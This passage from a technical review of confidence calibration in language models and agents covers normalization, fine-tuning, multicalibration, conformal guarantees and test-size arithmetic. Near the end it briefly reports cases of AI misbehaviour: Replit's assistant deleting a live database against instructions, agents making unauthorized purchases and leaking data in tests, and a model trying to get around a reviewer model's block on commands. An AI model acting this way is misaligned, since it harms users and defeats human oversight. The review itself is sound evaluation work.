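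DINCO has the model rate its own answer $c_0$ and each alternative $c$ in separate prompts, so that it can't simply make the numbers add up. It then divides by the total:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_c w_c\,f(c)\bigr)}$$

The weight $w_c$ comes from a small language model that checks whether an alternative contradicts the main answer and isn't a rewording of another alternative. If the answering model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1975, the total is 150%, and dividing by that total lowers its confidence in 1980 to 40%. The last step averages this with the share of sampled answers that agree. If three of five sampled answers are 1980, the final confidence is 50%.

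This correction has no fitted parameters, so it can't depend on the difficulty of a fitting set. It also tends to be larger when the model is wrong. On trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence over ten candidate answers was higher on average for the questions it got wrong.

With a budget of ten calls, DINCO's average ECE was lower than the best alternative's by 0.077 on trivia questions and by 0.092 on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. The improvement on SimpleQA varied widely between models. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.089 with DINCO and 0.220 with agreement alone, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.088 with DINCO and 0.098 with the probability of the answer's tokens. Qwen3-1.7B was better calibrated on trivia without the agreement step. For Qwen3-8B, agreement across 100 samples still performed worse than DINCO, although it used 7.6 times the resources.

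DINCO works much better with access to token probabilities. When the researchers used only GPT-4.1's written output, DINCO's ECE rose to 0.161 and its AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.605. Agreement alone ranked answers far better than this text-only version, with an AUROC of 0.750.

### Distractors as a tool and as a load

Both methods use distractors to estimate confidence in an answer to a clean question. Neither method's main results cover the separate task of staying calibrated when the question already comes with distracting text.

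A method could do the first well and fail at the second. Suppose a false passage has already led a model to choose label B. CaliDist would test whether the model moves from B to another label. If the passage is convincing, the model might stick with B and stay confident, so its wrong answer would look reliable. DINCO could fail too. The model would rate B highly and the alternatives low, so normalizing would barely lower its confidence in B. DINCO might do better when two passages disagree. If the model gave 90% to each passage's answer, DINCO would cut both to 50% before averaging with agreement.

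In its one test on harder tasks, CaliDist fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on easier tasks, such as commonsense questions, and applied them to harder ones, such as algebra problems. ECE was lower than without correction and often lower than with agreement. The harder tasks contained no added text, so this is evidence about difficulty.

### NOVA

Liu and colleagues, who measured how misleading passages ruin calibration, also fine-tuned models to handle such passages. Their method, NOVA, is based on three rules:

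- If any passage is misleading, the model should answer from its own knowledge, with the confidence it would have without passages.
- If some passages are irrelevant, its answer and confidence should be the same as if they were absent.
- If no passage helps, it should answer from its own knowledge.

Liu and colleagues made training examples by combining HotpotQA questions with three kinds of passage sets: those with a good passage and at least one misleading one, those with a good passage and harmless noise, and those with no useful passage. Each model wrote 16 responses per question. In each, it judged every passage, judged whether the set pointed to one answer, and then gave an answer and a confidence.

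The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or did not mention the rules, which they checked only by searching for keywords such as "rules". For each question, they kept the response whose confidence was closest to the outcome (100% for a right answer, 0% for a wrong one). After they balanced the three kinds of passage set, 1,945 of each model's 96,000 responses remained for fine-tuning.

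The reported gains of 10.9% and 8.0% are in percentage points of ECE. The table gives averages over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The middle column shows results for untrained models with the rules in their prompt.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three written passages, four datasets | 0.405 | 0.350 | 0.296 |
| Five written passages, two datasets | 0.277 | 0.229 | 0.198 |
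| Real search by keywords, four datasets | 0.464 | 0.408 | 0.318 |
| Real search by meaning, four datasets | 0.492 | 0.399 | 0.300 |

Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, achieved about half of NOVA's gain in the first test. The models were still badly calibrated after NOVA, with an ECE near 0.3 in three of the four tests. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points in three models and fell by about 5 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

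Liu and colleagues call the test with five passages out-of-distribution. It changes the amount of text, but it wasn't harder for the models. On the same two datasets, untrained models had an average ECE of 0.38 with three passages and 0.28 with five. The results with real search are better evidence that the training transfers, because those passages did not come from the program that wrote the training passages.

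For the two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, agreement among samples, without any fine-tuning, had a lower ECE (0.19 and 0.17) than NOVA's stated confidence (0.31 and 0.34). NOVA did better for the other two models. Agreement is therefore worth including among the corrections for noisy passages, even though it requires sampling several answers to each question.

### When confidence should change

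NOVA's second rule can conflict with calibration. If irrelevant text lowers accuracy, as Akimitsu's red herrings did, a calibrated model's confidence has to fall by the same amount.

The rule as written avoids this because it also requires the answer to stay the same. If the model's answers don't change, its accuracy doesn't either, so its confidence should stay the same. The conflict arises when training makes confidence steadier than the answers, because the text should affect confidence as much as it affects accuracy.

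A low overall ECE doesn't show which has happened. Liu and colleagues replaced the untrained model's responses with NOVA's on one group of questions at a time. For the group that tests the second rule, this lowered overall ECE by 2.0 points in Qwen and 3.4 in Llama, compared with 4.1 to 7.5 points for the other two groups. The second rule may contribute least, but differences in group size could also explain the smaller drop. A direct check would compare accuracy and mean confidence with and without the irrelevant passages, before and after training.

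The first rule also makes the model discard good evidence, because it falls back on memory when a good passage and a misleading one disagree. In the example about the alien from *The Simpsons*, the trained Llama reported 10% confidence instead of 80%, which is much safer for the user, but it still didn't identify the correct passage.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

NOVA's way of choosing examples can also teach a model the wrong confidence. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 16 attempts, with 95% confidence, and incorrectly in the other 12, with 80% confidence. NOVA adds one of the correct answers to the training set because their confidence is closest to the outcome. The model then learns to report 95% confidence on a question it gets right a quarter of the time, unless something in its reasoning distinguishes the correct attempts from the incorrect ones.

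Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, use all the attempts instead. Their models state a confidence before reasoning, $p_{\text{pre}}$, and another after answering, $p_{\text{post}}$. Let $y$ be 1 if this attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\bar y$ be the share of all attempts at the same question that are right. Besides a reward for correct formatting, each attempt earns

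$$y + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{pre}}-\bar y)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{post}}-y)^2\bigr]$$

Without the first term, a model could get the full calibration reward by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. The squared errors are proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates. Hathidara also uses proper scoring rules to train agents.

The two targets differ because the model has more information after it answers. Before reasoning, it can only estimate its chance of answering the question correctly, which $\bar y$ measures with less noise than a single outcome does. After answering, it can also use evidence from that attempt, such as a mistake in its reasoning. Training $p_{\text{post}}$ towards $\bar y$ would teach it to ignore that evidence, because correct and incorrect attempts at a question would have the same target.

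Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems, and compared CALIBER with the earlier method RLCR and with simplified versions of three others. The table shows the larger model's ECE on mathematics and on three sets of questions outside its calibration training. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The models answered about 82% of the mathematics problems correctly, but only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions.

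| Training | When the model gives the confidence | Target | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | After | None | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | After | This attempt | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| COREA | After | All attempts | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.492 |
| DCPO | After | Average of the two | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
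| CoCA | Before | All attempts | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| CALIBER | Both (scored after) | One for each | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CoCA's row shows that a good ECE can be misleading. On each of the three unfamiliar datasets, its accuracy and ECE add up to about 80%, which suggests that its average confidence was about 80% each time. Its confidence on mathematics was probably about 80% too. The model had apparently learned to report a single confidence level that suited the training problems. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.51, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

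CALIBER's confidence fell on harder questions, but not by enough. Between mathematics and SimpleQA, the larger model's accuracy fell by 77 points and its confidence by roughly 37, from about 82% to 45%. The model trained only for right answers stayed above 99% confident on both. In the 7-billion-parameter version, CALIBER's accuracy fell by 73 points and its confidence by roughly 43. Confidence fell by about half a point for each point of accuracy lost, close to the average for untrained models on LifeEval, but the shift in difficulty here is much larger and the prompt gives no indication of it.

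Matching each confidence to its own target seems to matter most on unfamiliar questions. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE rose for both models on all three unfamiliar datasets, but on mathematics the smaller model did slightly better with the swap. CALIBER was not always best at ranking answers. On GPQA, the smaller model's AUROC was only 0.585.

### Fitting a correction to the load

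The methods differ in what they require and in how far researchers have tested them under load.

| Method | Cost of each answer | Access | Data for fitting | Change of load tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Almost nothing extra | Any confidence score | Labelled examples from the task | New tasks |
| *CaliDist* | At least one extra call for each rejected label | Written output, but better with token probabilities | 200 labelled examples per task | Harder tasks |
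| DINCO | About ten calls | Written output, but much better with token probabilities | None | None in the main tests |
| NOVA | One longer response | Model weights | About 2,000 filtered responses | More passages, real search |
| CALIBER | One response with two confidences | Model weights | 30,000 problems with checkable answers | New subjects, much harder questions |

None of these tests covers long irrelevant inputs or ambiguous questions. Fine-tuning a model to reason at its usual length even when inputs are long recovered little accuracy, and its effect on confidence is unknown.

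Someone who knows what load to expect can collect labelled examples under that load and fit a correction to them. Sixteen examples give only a rough fit, because at 60% accuracy the 95% interval is about ±24 points. With 100 examples, it shrinks to about ±10 points.

The correction also has to vary with the difficulty of the input. Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence but gets 75% right on clean inputs and 55% on hard ones. A single correction fitted to an even mixture would report 65% for every input, which is right on average but 10 points too low on clean inputs and 10 points too high on hard ones. A program can count tokens or passages and apply a separate correction at each level. It can correct for misleading passages this way only if it can recognize them, and then it could remove them instead.

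## What must hold before an agent acts on its own confidence?

An agent's confidence must be accurate in the conditions it is working in, not only on average across all conditions. Among the cases with confidence $c$ at load level $l$, the agent should succeed in a share $c$:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{confidence}=c,\ \text{load}=l) = c \quad \text{for every } l \text{ that matters}$$

For a single irreversible action, such as a payment, success means the action is right, while for a long task it means the whole run eventually succeeds. A load level matters if the agent will encounter it in use and the success rate at that level could change what the agent should do.

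### The same 90% in light and heavy conditions

Suppose an agent always reports 90% confidence, and half its tasks come with heavy load. A success gains 1 point, a failure loses 9, and doing nothing scores 0. If $p$ is the chance of success, acting scores $p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 90%.

| Conditions | Stated confidence | Success rate | Average value of acting |
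|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 98% | +0.8 |
| Heavy | 90% | 82% | −0.8 |
| Equal mixture | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The agent's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero over the mixture. But it gains nothing on average if it always acts, whereas it would gain 0.4 points per task if it acted only in light conditions.

To be useful, an agent needs discrimination as well as calibration at each load level. Suppose half the heavy tasks have a 99% chance of success and half have a 65% chance. An agent that reports 82% for all of them is calibrated, but it shouldn't act on any of them. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart can act on the first kind and gain an average of 0.9 points per task.

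### Models that ignore the stakes

If a failure costs $\lambda$ times what a success gains, acting is worthwhile when

$$p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models apply this rule. They told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100 points, and let them abstain for 0 points. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

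The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score from −0.73 to −0.19, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. Their ECEs were between 0.47 and 0.85, and a correct decision rule can't make up for confidence that is so poorly calibrated.

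Training may make models more responsive to the stakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test instructions state a confidence target, such as 90%, which corresponds to a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer. A model that answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the target is called behaviorally calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that trained models gave far fewer wrong answers to hard mathematics problems as the target rose. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which describes training for the same purpose, notes that an earlier method failed to make models behave differently at different targets.

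### Calibration within groups

The requirement at the start of this section is a case of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues developed in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to make predictions about people fairer. A lender could predict that everyone in a poor community has that community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would turn away even the members most likely to repay.

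Multicalibration requires calibration in every group $G$ from a chosen collection. In each group and each confidence bin $B$, the average gap between outcome $y$ and confidence $c$ must stay within a tolerance $\kappa$:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - c \mid x \in G,\ c \in B\,]\,\bigr| \le \kappa$$

The basic algorithm finds a group and confidence level where the gap is too large, shifts those predictions, and repeats until no such gap is left. The groups can overlap. For an agent, one group might be inputs over 64,000 tokens and another inputs with search results.

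Each group has to be reasonably large. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound on the number of labelled examples needed grows slowly with the number of groups but very quickly as the smallest group shrinks. Halving that group's share multiplies the bound by 64, though they also prove a better one. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to groups of prompts, points out that giving every input its own group would require the predictor to know each input's true probability.

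A program must also be able to tell which group an input belongs to, which is hard for false passages and ambiguous requests. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to correct the biases of a model that compares answers, without using labels for the groups in which the model is biased. The method uses a numerical representation of each comparison, and its guarantee covers only groups whose error pattern can be recovered from that representation. If nothing in the representation distinguishes a false passage from a true one, the method can't help.

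Multicalibration can work in practice. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that its multicalibration method lowered ECE for 86% of more than 120 models on one company's machine-learning platform. About one model in seven did not improve, so the correction itself needs testing.

### What statistical guarantees cover

Other methods leave the model's confidence unchanged and choose a threshold for acting on it. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied this in two families of models, Laya and Jev, which choose between options the user supplies and return a probability for each. The system accepts decisions with confidence above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. The aim is for a stated share of the accepted decisions, such as 95%, to be right.

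An obvious method picks the lowest confidence threshold at which accuracy on a labelled sample reaches the target. This failed in 147 of 190 evaluations. Near the chosen threshold, sample accuracy overestimates true accuracy about half the time, so true accuracy misses the target about as often. A stricter method, Learn then Test, starts at the highest threshold and works down. It accepts a threshold only if a statistical test rules out accuracy below the target, and it stops at the first threshold that fails the test. This method passed all 190 evaluations.

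Those evaluations drew the sample and the test cases from the same pool. On about 3,000 new items for each of two languages, Learn then Test and a similar method met the target in four of six cases. When Brom set Jev's threshold on English requests, the threshold met a 95% target in only 8 of 51 versions in other languages. Thresholds set on clean text also failed to meet their targets on text with ordinary typing errors.

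Conformal prediction guarantees that a set of answers contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method uses labelled examples to score how badly each right answer fits the model's predictions, then finds a cutoff that about 90% of those scores stay below. For a new question, the set includes every candidate answer that scores below the cutoff. But the standard guarantee is also an average. It can hold even if the set contains the right answer 98% of the time in light conditions and only 82% in heavy ones.

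An agent usually needs one action rather than a set. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) adapts the approach to control the error rate among the answers a system accepts.

The guarantee depends on how the model will be used as well as on the questions. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models that answered alone, then showed them unanimous wrong answers from other agents. Coverage, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer, fell from 90% to 74% on the same questions. A safeguard meant to decide when to act and when to ask for help also failed. Among answers that the other agents had changed, it acted on the attacker's answer in 12% of cases overall and in 71% for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B.

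The effects of some changes can be repaired. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new prompts, and improved coverage when the subject of the questions changed. The method requires such examples, and Afrin and Shihab's proof rules out a general repair from unlabelled inputs.

A rare unforeseen condition can lower an agent's overall success rate only slightly. Suppose an agent succeeds in 99% of the cases it accepts, and then 5% of its accepted cases start coming from an untested condition. Its overall success rate is still at least 94%, because $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94$, but it could fail every time in the new condition. A system can refuse to act on inputs visibly outside the tested range, such as longer ones, but it can't recognize every new condition.

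### Testing each kind of load

An adequate test would give an agent the same tasks with and without each of the four kinds of load. Testing each load separately takes five versions of every task, including the plain one. Testing every combination takes 16 versions, but only the combinations can show whether, for example, irrelevant passages do more harm in a long input than in a short one.

Irrelevant text always makes the input longer, so to separate the effect of distraction from the effect of length, the version with useless passages mixed into the evidence should be as long as the version with unrelated text before the task. In the ambiguous versions, requests for clarification should be counted separately from right and wrong answers.

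The test should collect both stated and token-level confidence, and the token-level measure should capture more than how well the answer follows from the reasoning. For each version, the test should report accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC, with margins of error. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does part of this for models that make single decisions. It reports how much accuracy and ECE change when the input is altered.

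Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test of agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Agents rated their confidence after finishing.

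Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, but discrimination improved only on the customer-service tasks and got worse on GAIA in some of the newest models. Calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy. This ratio doesn't show whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

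Of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had errors, such as wrong answers or unclear instructions. In the same study, removing these tasks made the agents look much better calibrated.

### How many cases does a 99% claim need?

A small test can reveal a large failure. With 100 tasks at each load level, the agent in the earlier example would succeed on about 98% at one level and 82% at the other. The 95% margins of error would be roughly 3 and 8 points, so the difference would be obvious.

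Confirming that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence takes about 300 independent cases, even if none of them fail. If the true success rate were exactly 99%, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases would be $0.99^n$. This drops below 5% at $n = 299$, so 299 cases without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. One failure raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628. Brom's Bayesian version of the calculation gives 298 cases when there are no failures.

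The 299-case test is also hard to pass. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would finish it without a failure only 22% of the time. For that agent to have an 80% chance of passing, the test would need about 2,000 cases and allow a dozen failures. Even a perfect agent would probably fail the 299-case test if 1% of the answer key were wrong.

Only runs in which the agent reports high confidence count towards these totals. If it reports 99% in one run out of ten, it needs about 3,000 runs to produce 299 such cases, or 48,000 for all 16 versions. Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than new tasks. With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the required number of runs triples. For comparison, the 26 clean customer-service tasks give 130 runs per agent. Even if all 130 were independent and succeeded, they would support a success rate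 of only 97.7%.

The cost of a failure determines both the confidence that an agent needs and the size of the test.

| Cost of a failure (a success gains 1) | Confidence needed to act | Cases without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 29 |
| 99 | 99% | 299 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99,999 | 99.999% | About 300,000 |

The number of cases is about three times the cost. For very costly failures, making the failure less harmful is usually more practical than proving that the agent's confidence is accurate enough.

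Rounding can limit which confidence thresholds are usable. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and in Brom's tests about three-quarters of its answers gave one option a probability of 1.00. A user can't apply a 99.9% threshold to these scores, because 99.6% and 99.99% both appear as 1.00.

### Choosing what to do instead

An agent can decide not to act based on a confidence of 60%, but what it should do instead depends on why its chance of success is low.

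| Likely cause | Possible sign | First action |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several readings | Different readings lead to different actions | Ask the user |
| The agent lacks a fact | No source supports the answer, or sampled answers vary | Retrieve more evidence |
| Some material may be false | Sources conflict | Check the sources, and stop if the conflict remains |
| The input is long or cluttered | More tokens than in the tests | Shorten the context and redo the step |
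| The task is too hard | Confidence stays low after the other steps | Stop or hand over to a person |

In the earlier example, acting with a 60% chance of success is worth −3 points. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 points for asking a question. If the doubt comes from ambiguity and the reply raises the chance of success to 97%, asking and then acting is worth $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ points. If the task is too hard, the reply doesn't improve the chance of success, and the agent stops with a loss of 0.1 points.

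Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, recommend abstaining when the input is ambiguous and retrieving evidence when knowledge is missing. Abstaining makes sense if nobody is available to clarify the request, but otherwise the agent can often complete the task by asking a question.

Brom proves that no choice of threshold can make accepted decisions more accurate than the information in the input allows. For the question about when *The Office* ended, the agent can get the missing information by asking which version the user means. Retrieval can supply a fact that the input lacks.

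Li and colleagues found that their web-search agents gave little useful warning halfway through a run. They recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. By the end, confidence had risen by an average of 15 points in successful runs and fallen by 6 in failed ones, compared with the average over the first 70% of the run. But restarting only works if the first attempt did no lasting harm, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

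### External checks and reversible actions

A system can also be made safer without accurate confidence. If a check catches a share $d$ of failures before they do harm, acting is worth

$$p - \lambda\,(1-d)\,(1-p)$$

assuming that the check costs nothing and never blocks a right action. With a check that catches 80% of failures, the agent in the earlier example gains an average of 0.94 points in light conditions and 0.50 in heavy ones. Acting is now worthwhile in both, even though the agent still reports 90% in each. Making an action reversible has a similar effect by lowering $\lambda$.

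An agent's confidence that it will succeed also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, and argues for testing whether agents' actions are recoverable. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live database against instructions. They argue that agents with more autonomy should meet stricter reliability requirements. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful if a person reviews its work, but not if it works alone.

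OpenAI tells its agents to get the user's approval before certain kinds of action, such as purchases, however confident they are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the effect of this instruction in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes such as unauthorized purchases and data leaks. The instruction cut the rate of these mistakes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of data leaks stayed at about 4%.

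This check works only if the model follows the instruction, so it isn't fully external. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, also has a second model that reviews certain commands and can block them. In tests that began just after a block, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

The best defence of self-reported confidence is that checks take effort and are imperfect. Many tasks, such as answering a research question, have no quick way to check the answer. A person who has to approve every action may stop reading the requests carefully. Confidence can help reviewers focus on the cases most likely to fail, and it only has to rank the cases well to do this.

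The load that makes an agent fail can also make a check fail. A false passage that misleads the agent may also mislead a second model that reads it. In the earlier example, if the check caught 80% of failures in light conditions but only 40% in heavy ones, acting in heavy conditions would again lose points on average. Checks therefore have to be measured at each load level too. A test that runs the agent's code, or a limit on how much the agent can spend, is less likely to have this problem than a review by another model.

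When no check is available, an agent has to rely on its confidence to decide whether to act, and the right threshold depends heavily on how that confidence is measured. In tests of single decisions inside agent loops, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that Gemma's token-level confidence averaged 98% at 79% accuracy, so an agent using it would rarely fall below a threshold for asking for help. Vega-27B was nearly as accurate, at 78%, but its confidence averaged 51%, so with the same threshold it would often ask for help unnecessarily.

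### What developers report

Developers rarely publish the figures needed to choose such a threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included some. They propose that every benchmark result come with a calibration score and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw.

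OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra says the model makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes, but error rates alone don't show whether its confidence was lower when it was wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports abstentions as well as right and wrong answers. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. If that score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, it suits a user who wants an answer whenever the model is at least 50% sure. A user who loses nine points for each mistake could rank the two models differently.

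*ConfidenceBench* (2026), an independent evaluation, scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Even a perfect score on 200 questions would only support the claim that a model succeeds at least 98.5% of the time. A test of this size can be used to compare models, but it can't justify letting one act alone at 99% confidence.
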